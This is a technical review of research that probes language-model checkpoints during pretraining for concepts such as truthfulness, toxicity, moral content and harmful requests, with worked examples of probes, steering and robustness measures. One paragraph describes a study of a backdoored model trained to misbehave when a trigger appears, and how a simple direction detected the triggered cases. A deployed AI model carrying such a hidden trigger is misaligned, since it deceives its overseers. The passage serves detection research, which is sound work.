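# Probing language models during pretraining for concepts of honesty, harm and AI identity

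## Checkpoint series and the tools for reading them

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. During training, its developers save copies of its weights, called checkpoints. Most developers publish only the last checkpoint or none at all, but a few publish the whole series. Researchers have used these series to look for the point in training when a model's internal activity starts to separate true statements from false ones, harmful requests from harmless ones, or text about an AI from text about a person.

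Researchers probe language models during pretraining mainly to learn when a concept becomes readable inside a model, and whether reading it helps predict what the model will do once its developers have turned it into an assistant.

The second question arises because developers build assistants in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model predicts tokens in mostly web text. Newer recipes add midtraining, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes as the last 5 to 10 percent of the computation. During this stage, the learning rate falls linearly to zero and the data shifts toward better web documents, curated sources and synthetic mathematics. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing requests.

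Post-training supplies those habits, usually in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example conversations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own answers, for instance when a program confirms that its solution to a maths problem is correct. These steps use very few tokens compared with pretraining. For OLMo 3, an open model family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives about 45 billion tokens for post-training, less than one percent of the 5.93 trillion for pretraining.

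An internal signal that separates true statements from false ones in a finished assistant may date from the first days of pretraining, from midtraining, or from DPO, and the final weights are compatible with all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes up Naomi Saphra's argument that studying only the final checkpoint risks getting both the origin and the function of a structure wrong. Some structures also disappear before training ends. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt appeared and later gave way to memorized answers while the training loss was still falling, leaving no trace in the last checkpoint that a researcher would know to look for.

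### The public series

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for checkpoint series with *Pythia*, a suite of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public text collection, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each run took 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), or about 300 billion tokens in total. They saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, which gives 154 checkpoints per model. All sizes trained on the same version of the Pile received the same text in the same order, and a tool reconstructs exactly which text came before a given checkpoint.

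They found that in the models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45 percent of the way through training. Researchers could not have dated this change from the final weights alone. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes later additions to the suite, including a model of only 14 million parameters and nine further training runs from different random seeds. The extra runs let researchers check whether an onset is due to the training recipe or to chance in a single run.

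Pythia is old, and its 300 billion tokens are few by current standards. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, released Amber, a single model of 6.7 billion parameters with 360 checkpoints over 1.26 trillion tokens. They shuffled the whole dataset before cutting it into 360 equal chunks, so neighboring checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart and the mix of sources stays the same throughout. This makes it easier to date when concepts form, because a sudden change in Amber can't come from a change in that mix. Amber comes with two tuned versions, AmberChat (instruction-tuned) and AmberSafe (tuned further with DPO). The developers started AmberSafe from checkpoint 355, not the last one, which matters when comparing it with its base.

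The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI. Walsh and colleagues released OLMo 2 at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, with thousands of intermediate checkpoints and with Instruct versions that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 7B model, they ran midtraining three times, on 50 billion tokens each in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights to produce the released base model. A jump between the last pretraining checkpoint and the base model therefore mixes the effects of new data, a falling learning rate and averaging. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a separate early-training series from the 1B OLMo 2 model. It has 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens.

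OLMo 3 followed with 7B and 32B models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all intermediate checkpoints and the end point of every stage, including separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning models. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training, and OLMo 2's midtraining data also has some instruction data. "Base model" is therefore slightly misleading here. If a researcher finds a concept of an assistant in the OLMo 3 base model, the cleaner test is to look for it in the last checkpoint before midtraining.

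The main pretraining stage of OLMo 3 7B used 5.93 trillion tokens, according to the technical report by Ettinger and colleagues, which lists 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or 4,194,304 tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, which uses the model, gives the same total, but Reblitz-Richardson, who also uses it, gives about 10 trillion. Multiplying Reblitz-Richardson's last checkpoint, step 1,413,814, by the tokens per step also gives 5.93 trillion, so the step numbers in that study are fine and only the token total is wrong. The error affects anything expressed as a share of training, since one percent of the stage is 59 billion tokens rather than 100 billion.

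| Series | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Stages between pretraining and base model | Checkpoints | Tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 0.30T | none | 154 per model | none in the suite |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | none | 360 | AmberChat, AmberSafe |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 3.90T, 5T, 6.06T | midtraining: 3 × 50B (7B); 3 × 100B plus 300B (13B, 32B) | thousands across the family | Instruct, via SFT, DPO and RL |
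| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.93T, 5.5T | 100B midtraining, then 50B (7B) or 100B (32B) on long documents | all that were saved | Think and Instruct, each via SFT, DPO and RL; RL-Zero |

Apertus is a multilingual model family with its own data mix, tokenizer and training recipe, and Ettinger and colleagues count it among the fully open releases. It comes in 8B and 70B sizes, each with an additional Instruct version. Its main use in this field so far is to check results found on other models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) ran their analysis on OLMo 3 7B and repeated it on Apertus 8B to see whether the result depended on one developer's choices.

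The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change during training. Pythia has eleven checkpoints within its first 1.1 billion tokens, whereas Amber's first comes after 3.5 billion, when the model may already have changed a good deal. Researchers also rarely use every checkpoint in a series. For one measurement on OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson used five checkpoints roughly 1.5 trillion tokens apart, which is close enough to show a slow trend but too far apart to date anything in the first quarter of training. When models differ in size, the number of tokens seen is a better measure of progress than the percentage of training completed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), a study of how Pythia models perform simple tasks, found that abilities tend to appear after about the same number of tokens regardless of model size.

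### From activations to scores

An activation is the value of some internal vector for a given input. The vector that matters most here is the residual stream. A transformer, the standard design for language models, carries one vector per token from layer to layer, and every layer adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, for layer *l*:

h(*l*) = h(*l*−1) + attention output(*l*) + MLP output(*l*)

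Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms it within each token's position. OLMo 3 7B has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. A sentence therefore produces a grid of vectors, one for each token at each layer, and a researcher has to choose which to read. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the last token of each text, while Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all tokens. Numbers from the two studies aren't directly comparable, though neither choice is wrong.

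A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on such activations while the model itself stays frozen. It has one weight per dimension and computes

score = w · h + b

where w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. A positive score means the probe puts the text in the positive class, for example "true". Training adjusts w and b until the probe makes as few errors as possible on labeled examples, and the researcher then reports its accuracy on examples held back from training.

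A cheaper way to get a direction needs no training at all. The difference-in-means direction is

v = mean(h over positive examples) − mean(h over negative examples)

and the score of a new activation is h · v. The same vector can also serve as a steering vector. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the residual stream,

h → h + αv

and checks whether the text changes in the expected way. The number α sets the strength.

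As a small example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true statements give the activations (2, 0) and (4, 2), and two false ones give (2.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 3.5). The class means are (3, 1) for true and (1, 2) for false. Their difference is v = (2, −1), so the score of any point is twice its first number minus its second. The true statements score 4 and 6, and the false ones score 4.5 and −4.5. The class means score 5 and 0, so a natural cutoff is the midpoint, 2.5. A new statement at (1.5, 2) scores 1 and is classified as false.

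One false statement scored 4.5 and ended up on the wrong side of the cutoff. (A trained probe would do no better here, since that point lies on the line between the two true ones.) AUROC puts a number on this kind of overlap. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

AUROC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative)

There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff. Moving the cutoff to 7 makes all four statements count as false, which lowers accuracy from 75 to 50 percent but leaves the AUROC unchanged. This is useful with checkpoints because activations change in size during training, so a cutoff from one checkpoint may be badly placed at another.

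Steering the statement at (1.5, 2) by adding v once moves it to (3.5, 1), where it scores 6, well inside the "true" range. Adding v four times moves it to (9.5, −2), far from any activation in the data. Something similar happens in real models. When Qian and colleagues steered AmberChat away from toxic text, stronger steering kept reducing toxicity, but past some point the output turned into repetition and gibberish.

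Because activations differ in size from one checkpoint to the next, a fixed α is a gentle push in one and a violent one in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore rescale the vector:

h → h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v and μ is the average length of the residual-stream vectors in the model under study, so c = 0.5 means a shift half as long as a typical activation.

Probes and mean differences both require the researcher to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how strongly each one is active. Training minimizes

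‖h − Dz‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first part rewards an accurate copy and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. These entries are called features, and researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues list several ways SAEs can fail. For example, 10 to 50 percent of the features in a badly tuned SAE may never activate.

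A model can keep the same information but move it to a different direction as training goes on, so a probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) from one checkpoint can lose accuracy at another. Researchers fit a new direction at a given checkpoint to test whether a concept is readable there, or apply an earlier direction unchanged (called transfer) to test whether that direction persists. Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several checkpoints together, are designed to track one feature across them. Researchers can also use newly fitted probes to find an onset, the first checkpoint at which a measure passes a threshold fixed in advance. Reblitz-Richardson also applies this idea to depth, defining the onset layer as the first layer at which a probe reaches 60 percent accuracy. An onset is only as meaningful as its threshold and test sentences, and probe accuracy tends to reach its ceiling early.

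### Decodable, used, acted on

If a probe separates true statements from false ones with 95 percent accuracy, that supports the claim that the information is decodable from the model's activations. Showing that the model uses the information, or that it acts on it, requires separate evidence for each, though people often infer both from decodability.

Even decodability takes some care. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up accidental patterns, or a property that merely travels with the concept, such as how common the words are. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 as a check for the first problem. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and subtracts:

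selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 90 percent on the concept and 85 percent on random labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity. Checkpoint series that include step 0, as Pythia and the small OLMo 2 series do, already contain another baseline. The model at step 0 has random weights and has learned nothing, so whatever a probe can read there comes from the words in the test sentences. Neither check catches a property that the model learns and that correlates with the concept. Catching that requires changing the test sentences.

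Directions also need a baseline. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The team took a difference-in-means direction from generic question pairs (is the assistant doing something dangerous, yes or no) that contained neither the trigger nor any bad behavior. The direction still picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The team's explanation was that triggered and ordinary activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. If so, the high score doesn't show that the model has a concept of its own dangerousness. Scoring a few hundred random directions on the same data shows how unusual a score like 0.99 is.

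To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers interfere with it. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h → h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-dimensional example, with v in place of w, the point (1.5, 2) moves to (1.1, 2.2). Its score becomes 0, as does every other point's, so that direction no longer carries any information. If the model then does worse at some task, it was using the information that was removed. If its output doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can also use activation patching, in which they copy the relevant component from the processing of one input into that of another and check whether the output shifts to match.

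Steering is weaker evidence. It shows that pushing activations along v can change the output, but the push may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, or work through an unrelated pathway. A steering experiment should at least include a random vector of the same length as a control, because any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both random and shuffled controls.

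Amber's behavior did not seem to track what could be read from its internal representations. Using material from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, Qian and colleagues could separate truthful from untruthful answers in its middle layers from early in pretraining. But when Liu and colleagues scored the model's own answers to the benchmark at all 360 checkpoints, the score seemed to fall as pretraining went on. A base model is trained to predict web text, which repeats many falsehoods, so it could represent the difference between true and false quite well without being more likely to give the true answer. The score changed again after post-training and depended on the tuning, with AmberChat scoring 40.7 and AmberSafe 55.4.

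## Trust-related and moral concepts in Amber and OLMo 2: probe accuracy rises early, then stops informing

In 2024, Qian and colleagues established a method for probing a whole pretraining run. They wanted to see when Amber's activations begin to separate the two sides of five trust-related distinctions. For each distinction, they turned an existing benchmark into a roughly balanced dataset of labeled sentences. They then trained a separate linear probe for each of Amber's 32 layers at each of its 360 checkpoints, or 11,520 probes per dataset.

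| Dimension | Dataset | The two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA | a question joined to a correct answer, or to a false one |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen | toxic or harmless statements about 13 minority groups |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus examples written by GPT-4 | texts that violate someone's privacy, or don't |
| Fairness | StereoSet | a context followed by a stereotyped sentence, or by another one |
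| Robustness | SST-2 | an original sentence, or a copy with some letters switched between upper and lower case |

Some of these labels are narrower than the names of their dimensions suggest. The robustness probe only detects odd capital letters, so its accuracy is little evidence that the model still answers well when its input is messy. (The paper gives the share of altered letters as 5 percent in one place and 20 percent in another.) For the privacy set, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the extra examples. The team kept those on which five of its judgments agreed, so borderline cases are probably rare.

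Probe accuracy rose over the earliest Amber checkpoints on all five datasets, then fluctuated until the end of training. It was highest in the middle layers, around the eighteenth. The team saw the same pattern in the first 60 checkpoints of the original OLMo 7B and concluded that models can distinguish these concepts early in pretraining. But Amber's first public checkpoint comes after 3.5 billion tokens, and the LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* describes harmfulness probes that succeed on a randomly initialized model by using word cues. The Amber curves therefore don't show how much of the accuracy depends on what the model learned in training.

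### Steering a finished model with an unfinished one

Qian and colleagues also tried to improve AmberChat, the instruction-tuned version of Amber, by adding difference-in-means vectors to its activations as it generated text. They computed these vectors at Amber's checkpoint 179, halfway through pretraining. The TruthfulQA vector raised the share of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 judge rated truthful from 39 to 73 percent. A vector computed from AmberChat raised it to 70 percent. Fine-tuning all of AmberChat's weights on correct answers from the same benchmark raised it to only 42 percent.

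The gain had side effects. AmberChat's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 36.6 to 33.6 percent, and its accuracy at recognizing stereotypes fell from 53.8 to 50.0 percent. Toxic output dropped from 9.2 to 3.6 percent, even though the vector was unrelated to toxicity. A vector built from StereoSet raised stereotype recognition to 58.0 percent but worsened answers to TruthfulQA. On the original OLMo 7B, a vector from checkpoint 279 raised the fine-tuned model's share of truthful answers from 47 to 67 percent.

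A direction from the middle of pretraining can thus still change behavior after supervised fine-tuning, about as well as a direction from the tuned model, which is good evidence that the direction persists. The evidence that it represents truth is weaker, because the team built the vector from other questions in the same benchmark, searched for the layer and strength that worked best, and didn't compare the vector with a random one of the same length. TruthfulQA also rewards answers that deny a popular myth, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to deny things.

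In another experiment, they left the activations unchanged and shifted the predictions of earlier checkpoints by the difference between AmberChat's predictions and those of the last pretraining checkpoint. Some of the shifted checkpoints then classified TruthfulQA answers better than AmberChat did. The team thought the earlier checkpoints already represented the distinction well and only failed to use it reliably in their predictions.

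### Fitting and compression

Qian and colleagues also followed the concepts with a second measure, mutual information, prompted by a 2023 theoretical result that linear probe accuracy bounds estimates of it. Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other:

I(X, Y) = ∫∫ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx dy

For each layer, they estimated how much the activations T depend on the input X, written I(T, X), and on the label Y, written I(T, Y). I(T, Y) kept rising through pretraining, while I(T, X) rose briefly and then fell for the rest of the run. They called the rise and fall of I(T, X) fitting and compression, after a 2017 theory of how smaller neural networks learn. On this account, the model first encodes as much as it can about its input and then gradually discards what it doesn't need.

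At first they didn't see the fitting phase, because I(T, X) only fell across the released checkpoints. They then restarted Amber's pretraining from random weights with the official code, saved checkpoints more often, and found that I(T, X) rose before the first released checkpoint.

The compression claim should be treated with some caution. Mutual information is very hard to compute for vectors with thousands of dimensions, so the team used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which depends on distances between activations and can change when the activations only grow or shrink. They also used the first layer's activations to represent the input, and training changes those too. Still, the steady rise of I(T, Y) suggests that something about how these concepts were represented kept changing while probe accuracy stayed flat.

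### Four onsets in the first 76 billion tokens

Reblitz-Richardson took up this problem in 2026 with a much finer series, the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The main test set has 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A probe has to separate the morally charged sentences, whether good or bad, from the neutral ones. The pairs cover the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The study uses the theory only to vary the subject matter of the examples.

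Averaged over the model's 16 layers, accuracy was 59 percent at step 0, 73 percent at step 1,000, 94 percent at step 4,000 and 95 percent at step 36,000. Step 4,000 is about 8 billion tokens into training, so if checkpoints were spaced like Amber's, nearly all of this rise would happen by the third one. Accuracy on all six moral categories leveled off by step 3,000. Authority seemed to rise first, but each category had only 16 test sentences, and authority led care by two sentences at step 1,000.

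For comparison with the moral probe, Reblitz-Richardson trained three others the same way. One separates positive from negative sentences ("excellent food" against "terrible food"). Another separates grammatical sentences from scrambled ones, such as "She handed finished the report". The third uses compositional moral pairs, whose moral difference depends on how several words combine. The onset threshold here is 70 percent accuracy, averaged over all layers.

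| Probe | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy of a word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Compositional moral pairs | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Syntax | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The last column comes from a classifier that has no access to the language model. It uses only the words in a sentence, weighted by rarity, and ignores their order. The higher its accuracy on a dataset, the earlier the probe for that dataset reaches its onset. The order of the onsets might therefore reflect how easy each dataset is to solve from single words, and Reblitz-Richardson concedes that timing alone can't separate the two explanations.

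The onsets are also approximate. The compositional figure averages four random splits of the data, which had onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. The other three probes had one split each, so it is unknown how much their onsets would vary with a different split. The 37 checkpoints cover only about 3.5 percent of the model's full training of roughly 2.2 trillion tokens.

### Morality in context

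The 200 compositional pairs were the hardest part of the study to build. Both sentences in a pair share the same action, and one or two mild words decide how it comes across. There are 50 pairs of each of four kinds:

- The motive changes: someone lies to her parents to protect her younger brother, or to humiliate him.
- The target changes: a man gives his last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger, or to a wealthy one.
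- The consequence changes: a secret keeps a sister safe, or keeps her hurt.
- The role changes: a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner, or a guilty one.

Reblitz-Richardson banned 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder" and "torture", and required the two sentences in each pair to share at least 60 percent of their content words. Meeting these conditions took about five rounds of rewriting. Some labels are still debatable. Giving bread to a wealthy stranger is odd rather than immoral, and it is morally problematic for a judge to take a gift to free a prisoner, whether or not the prisoner is guilty.

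The word-count classifier reached an accuracy of 0.63 on these pairs, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because words like "protect" recur in several pairs. A stronger test is to train a probe on three kinds of pair and apply it to the fourth, which shares almost no contrast words with them. In the finished 1B model, the probe averaged 0.85 on the kind it had not seen, about the same as on unseen pairs of familiar kinds, while the word-count classifier fell to 0.60. On the role pairs, where the word-count classifier did worst (0.57), the probe reached 0.81.

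This ability also formed early. The transfer score was 0.55 at step 0, 0.67 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and it leveled off near 0.82 around step 9,000. It passed 0.70 by step 3,000. The onset in the table is much later, probably because the table's average includes layers that carry little of this signal. The signal was strongest in layers 8 to 10.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context. The word-count baseline is too weak to establish that, because it treats words as unrelated symbols. A language model learns early that "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words and that "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant ones. A probe could learn this general good-or-bad signal from three kinds of pair and apply it to the fourth without using any information about the action itself. A better baseline would run the same transfer test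 on the model's word embeddings, the vectors that enter its first layer and contain no information from the surrounding words.

The bread pairs count against this objection, because their moral side has the sadder word and even the lowest of the four transfer scores was 0.80. The signal's peak in the middle of the network also helps, because the model has had several layers to combine words by then. So context probably plays some part, though the scores don't show how much.

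### Fragility

Once accuracy has reached 95 percent it can't rise much further, even if the two classes keep moving apart. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise a probe can take before it fails. The procedure is to train the probe on clean activations, add Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ) to every dimension of the test activations, and score the same probe again. This gives each layer a critical noise:

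critical noise = smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} at which accuracy falls below 0.6

If accuracy never falls below 0.6, the layer gets the maximum of 10. A low value means that the layer is fragile.

Suppose every test sentence in one layer lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary at a distance of 1. The noise moves each point toward the boundary or away from it, and the share that stays on the correct side is Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the distances in a second layer are 0.5, the share is Φ(0.5/σ).

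| Noise σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at distance 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy at distance 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Both probes classify perfectly without noise, but the critical noise is 10 for the first layer and 3 for the second. Redundancy has the same effect as distance. If a model spreads a distinction over four dimensions, with each class 0.5 from the midpoint in every dimension, the total distance is √(4 × 0.25) = 1. A model that separates two classes widely in one dimension can therefore have the same fragility as one that separates them slightly in many.

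For the moral-word probe on OLMo 2 1B, critical noise kept changing long after accuracy had stopped:

| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 7.81 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.94 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 | 7.40 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.95 | 6.12 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

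The rise up to step 4,000 adds little information, because a probe that starts below 60 percent accuracy fails at the smallest noise by definition. The later decline is new. The early layers became much more sensitive to noise and the middle layers somewhat more, while the late layers stayed at maximum robustness. Reblitz-Richardson calls this a robustness gradient.

However, the grid of noise levels is coarse. In the invented example, every distance above 0.76 gives a critical noise of 10, so the late layers' robustness could have doubled or halved without changing the table. The mean of 6.12 at step 36,000 would result from eight layers at 10, five at 3 and three at 1. If those are the values, the whole decline comes from eight layers that moved down one or two steps on the grid.

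The five checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B support only part of the claim. The final gradient across layers was similar, at about 2.0, 6.2 and 10. But mean critical noise rose from 2.7 at step 0 to 5.1 at step 353,000, then stayed near 5.3 for the remaining million steps. Over those million steps, mean critical noise in the larger model was nearly as flat as accuracy.

### How activation size distorts the measure

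Raw noise levels cause a more serious problem. If we halve all the activations in the first invented layer and retrain the probe, the distances halve too. The layer then has the accuracies in the second row of that table, and its critical noise falls from 10 to 3. But the two classes are as far apart as before relative to the size of the activations, so the lower value reflects a change of units and doesn't show that the concept has become more brittle.

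Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, passed 500 documents through the checkpoints of an earlier model in the family, OLMo 7B 0724. Activations tended to shrink over pretraining in all layers but the last, and they were smaller in early layers than in late ones. If the 1B model behaves the same way, as it plausibly could, raw critical noise would fall over training and be lowest in the early layers even if the moral distinction hadn't changed.

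Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the confound and defends raw noise because scale is constant within any one layer of one checkpoint. But the gradient is a comparison across layers and checkpoints, where scale isn't constant. Dividing the noise by the typical size of the layer's activations would correct for this. In an early version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson says this control had not yet been run and that the finding would be undercut if the gradient vanished under it.

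Because the grid is coarse, a layer already close to the threshold can slip from 10 to 3 after almost no change in scale. To go from 10 to 1 through scale alone, a layer's activations must shrink to less than a third of their size. Only about three early layers seem to have dropped that far. They are the best candidates for a real loss of robustness, provided that their activations didn't shrink that much between steps 4,000 and 36,000. For the other layers that moved, we can't tell from raw noise whether robustness changed or only scale.

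The compositional probe's results are similarly hard to interpret. Its mean critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, a drop much larger than the variation between four random splits. The representation may have become more brittle during training. But a probe with 77 percent accuracy is already close to the 60 percent threshold, so less noise is needed to push it below, and shrinking activations would also lower the critical noise.

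### Same accuracy, different fragility

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether fragility reveals differences in training data that accuracy misses. The experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune the step 1,000 checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B on three texts. The first text was a collection of fables and fairy tales from Aesop, Grimm and Andersen. The second repeated moral statements built from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong". The third, a control, was by Darwin.

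| Fine-tuning text | Tokens | Peak probe accuracy | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 247,000 | 0.74 | 7.38 | 6 |
| Moral statements | 500,000 | 0.75 | 5.63 | 10 |
| Darwin | 420,000 | 0.75 | 6.94 | 7 |

Probe accuracy was nearly equal across the three texts, but training on the moral statements left more layers fragile. The training loss on those statements fell from 5.5 to 1.0, far more than on the other two texts, so the model had largely memorized their templates. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this memorization produced narrow features that work on clean activations but fail under slight noise.

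The results fit a more modest interpretation. All three means exactly match what we would get if every fragile layer had a critical noise of 3 and every other layer had 10. In that case, the moral statements and Darwin differ in only three layers, where accuracy at σ = 3 fell below 60 percent for one text but not the other. Each condition ran once, without a fixed random seed. The texts also differ in length, so in 1,000 steps the model saw the tales about eight times and the moral statements about four times. Differences in activation size could also explain part of the gap, since this comparison used raw noise too, and Reblitz-Richardson lists it among the findings that scaled noise might undercut. A checkpoint trained on only 2 billion tokens is also a poor guide to how a finished model would respond to the same texts.

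The moral-word probe, on which most of the fragility results rest, has gaps of its own. Reblitz-Richardson describes three standard checks for it and ran none of them:

- Hold out every pair that contains a given word, such as "betray", and test the probe on those pairs.
- Test the probe on paraphrases of the sentences.
- Break the link between the moral label and surface features such as sentence length.

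The first version of the paper promised the results, and a later one argues that the compositional pairs make the first and third checks unnecessary. The pairs don't fully replace those checks, because they use a different probe and different sentences and so can't show what the original probe responds to. The study also has only one author and covers only English text and a single model family. But it took about six hours on a laptop and the code is public, so other researchers could run the missing checks quickly.

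### Where accuracy still informs

Fragility keeps changing after probe accuracy levels off, but at least one other measure does not. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one probe for each of the six moral categories and compared their directions. The directions partly overlapped without merging into a single moral direction, and this arrangement settled well before probe accuracy reached its ceiling. Even checkpoints from the first few thousand steps may be too late to show it forming.

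Probe accuracy remains useful when the task is hard enough. On harder truth tasks, probe error keeps falling through training, and *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) finds rising accuracy at several Pythia sizes for information that a model must take from its context. Among questions with six candidate answers that Pythia 1.4B answered wrongly, the study also counted those where a probe found the right answer. Over training, the cases in which the model gave that answer less than a one-in-six chance grew from 64 to 147, while those in which it gave at least that chance grew from 11 to 78. So the model's output caught up with the probe in some cases, but in many it did not. The exact growth is hard to interpret because the study chose the layer anew at each checkpoint.

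Moral concepts show a similar gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. In an exploratory test on OLMo 3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that probes did best around layer 10, in the middle of the finished network, whereas interventions had the largest effect at layer 0. That large effect isn't surprising, because intervening at layer 0 comes close to changing the words themselves. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz give more direct evidence in *Decoded but Unused*, which studies how a model's moral verdict changes when the same event is described differently. A linear probe could already read the framing in the pretrained network, but the framing had no causal effect on the network's judgment until after instruction tuning. The direction for framing was then 8.4 times more closely aligned with the direction for judgment than in the matching pretrained checkpoint.

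## Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3: telling a concept from a shortcut in the data

The public checkpoints for OLMo 3, unlike Amber's, begin at step 0, before any training. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, Daniele Pace, Bryan Maruyama and Lorenzo Pacchiardi tracked the distinction between harmful and harmless requests through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished Instruct model. A direction computed from the random weights already separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, and they spend much of the report trying to explain why.

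The work came out of MARS 4.0, a research mentorship program. It hasn't been peer reviewed, and the team calls it an exploratory report. They show most results as curves, with few exact numbers, but they released the code and the directions.

### Seven categories, one layer

The harmful prompts come from BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts harmful requests by type. The team used its seven most common categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 prompts for computing its direction and about 150 for testing it. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for training assistants. At every checkpoint, the team computed a difference-in-means direction for each category, pointing from the Alpaca mean to the category's mean. They also computed an eighth direction, for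 general harm, from a balanced mix of all seven categories.

| Stage | Checkpoints | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, steps 0 to 9,000 | 10 | 1,000 steps (4.2B tokens) |
| Pretraining, steps 10,000 to 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 steps (42B tokens) |
| Pretraining, steps 100,000 to 900,000 | 9 | 100,000 steps (419B tokens) |
| Midtraining | 5 | mostly 10,000 steps |
| Training on long documents | 2 | steps 1,000 and 10,000 |
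| Base, SFT, DPO, Instruct | 4 | one per stage |

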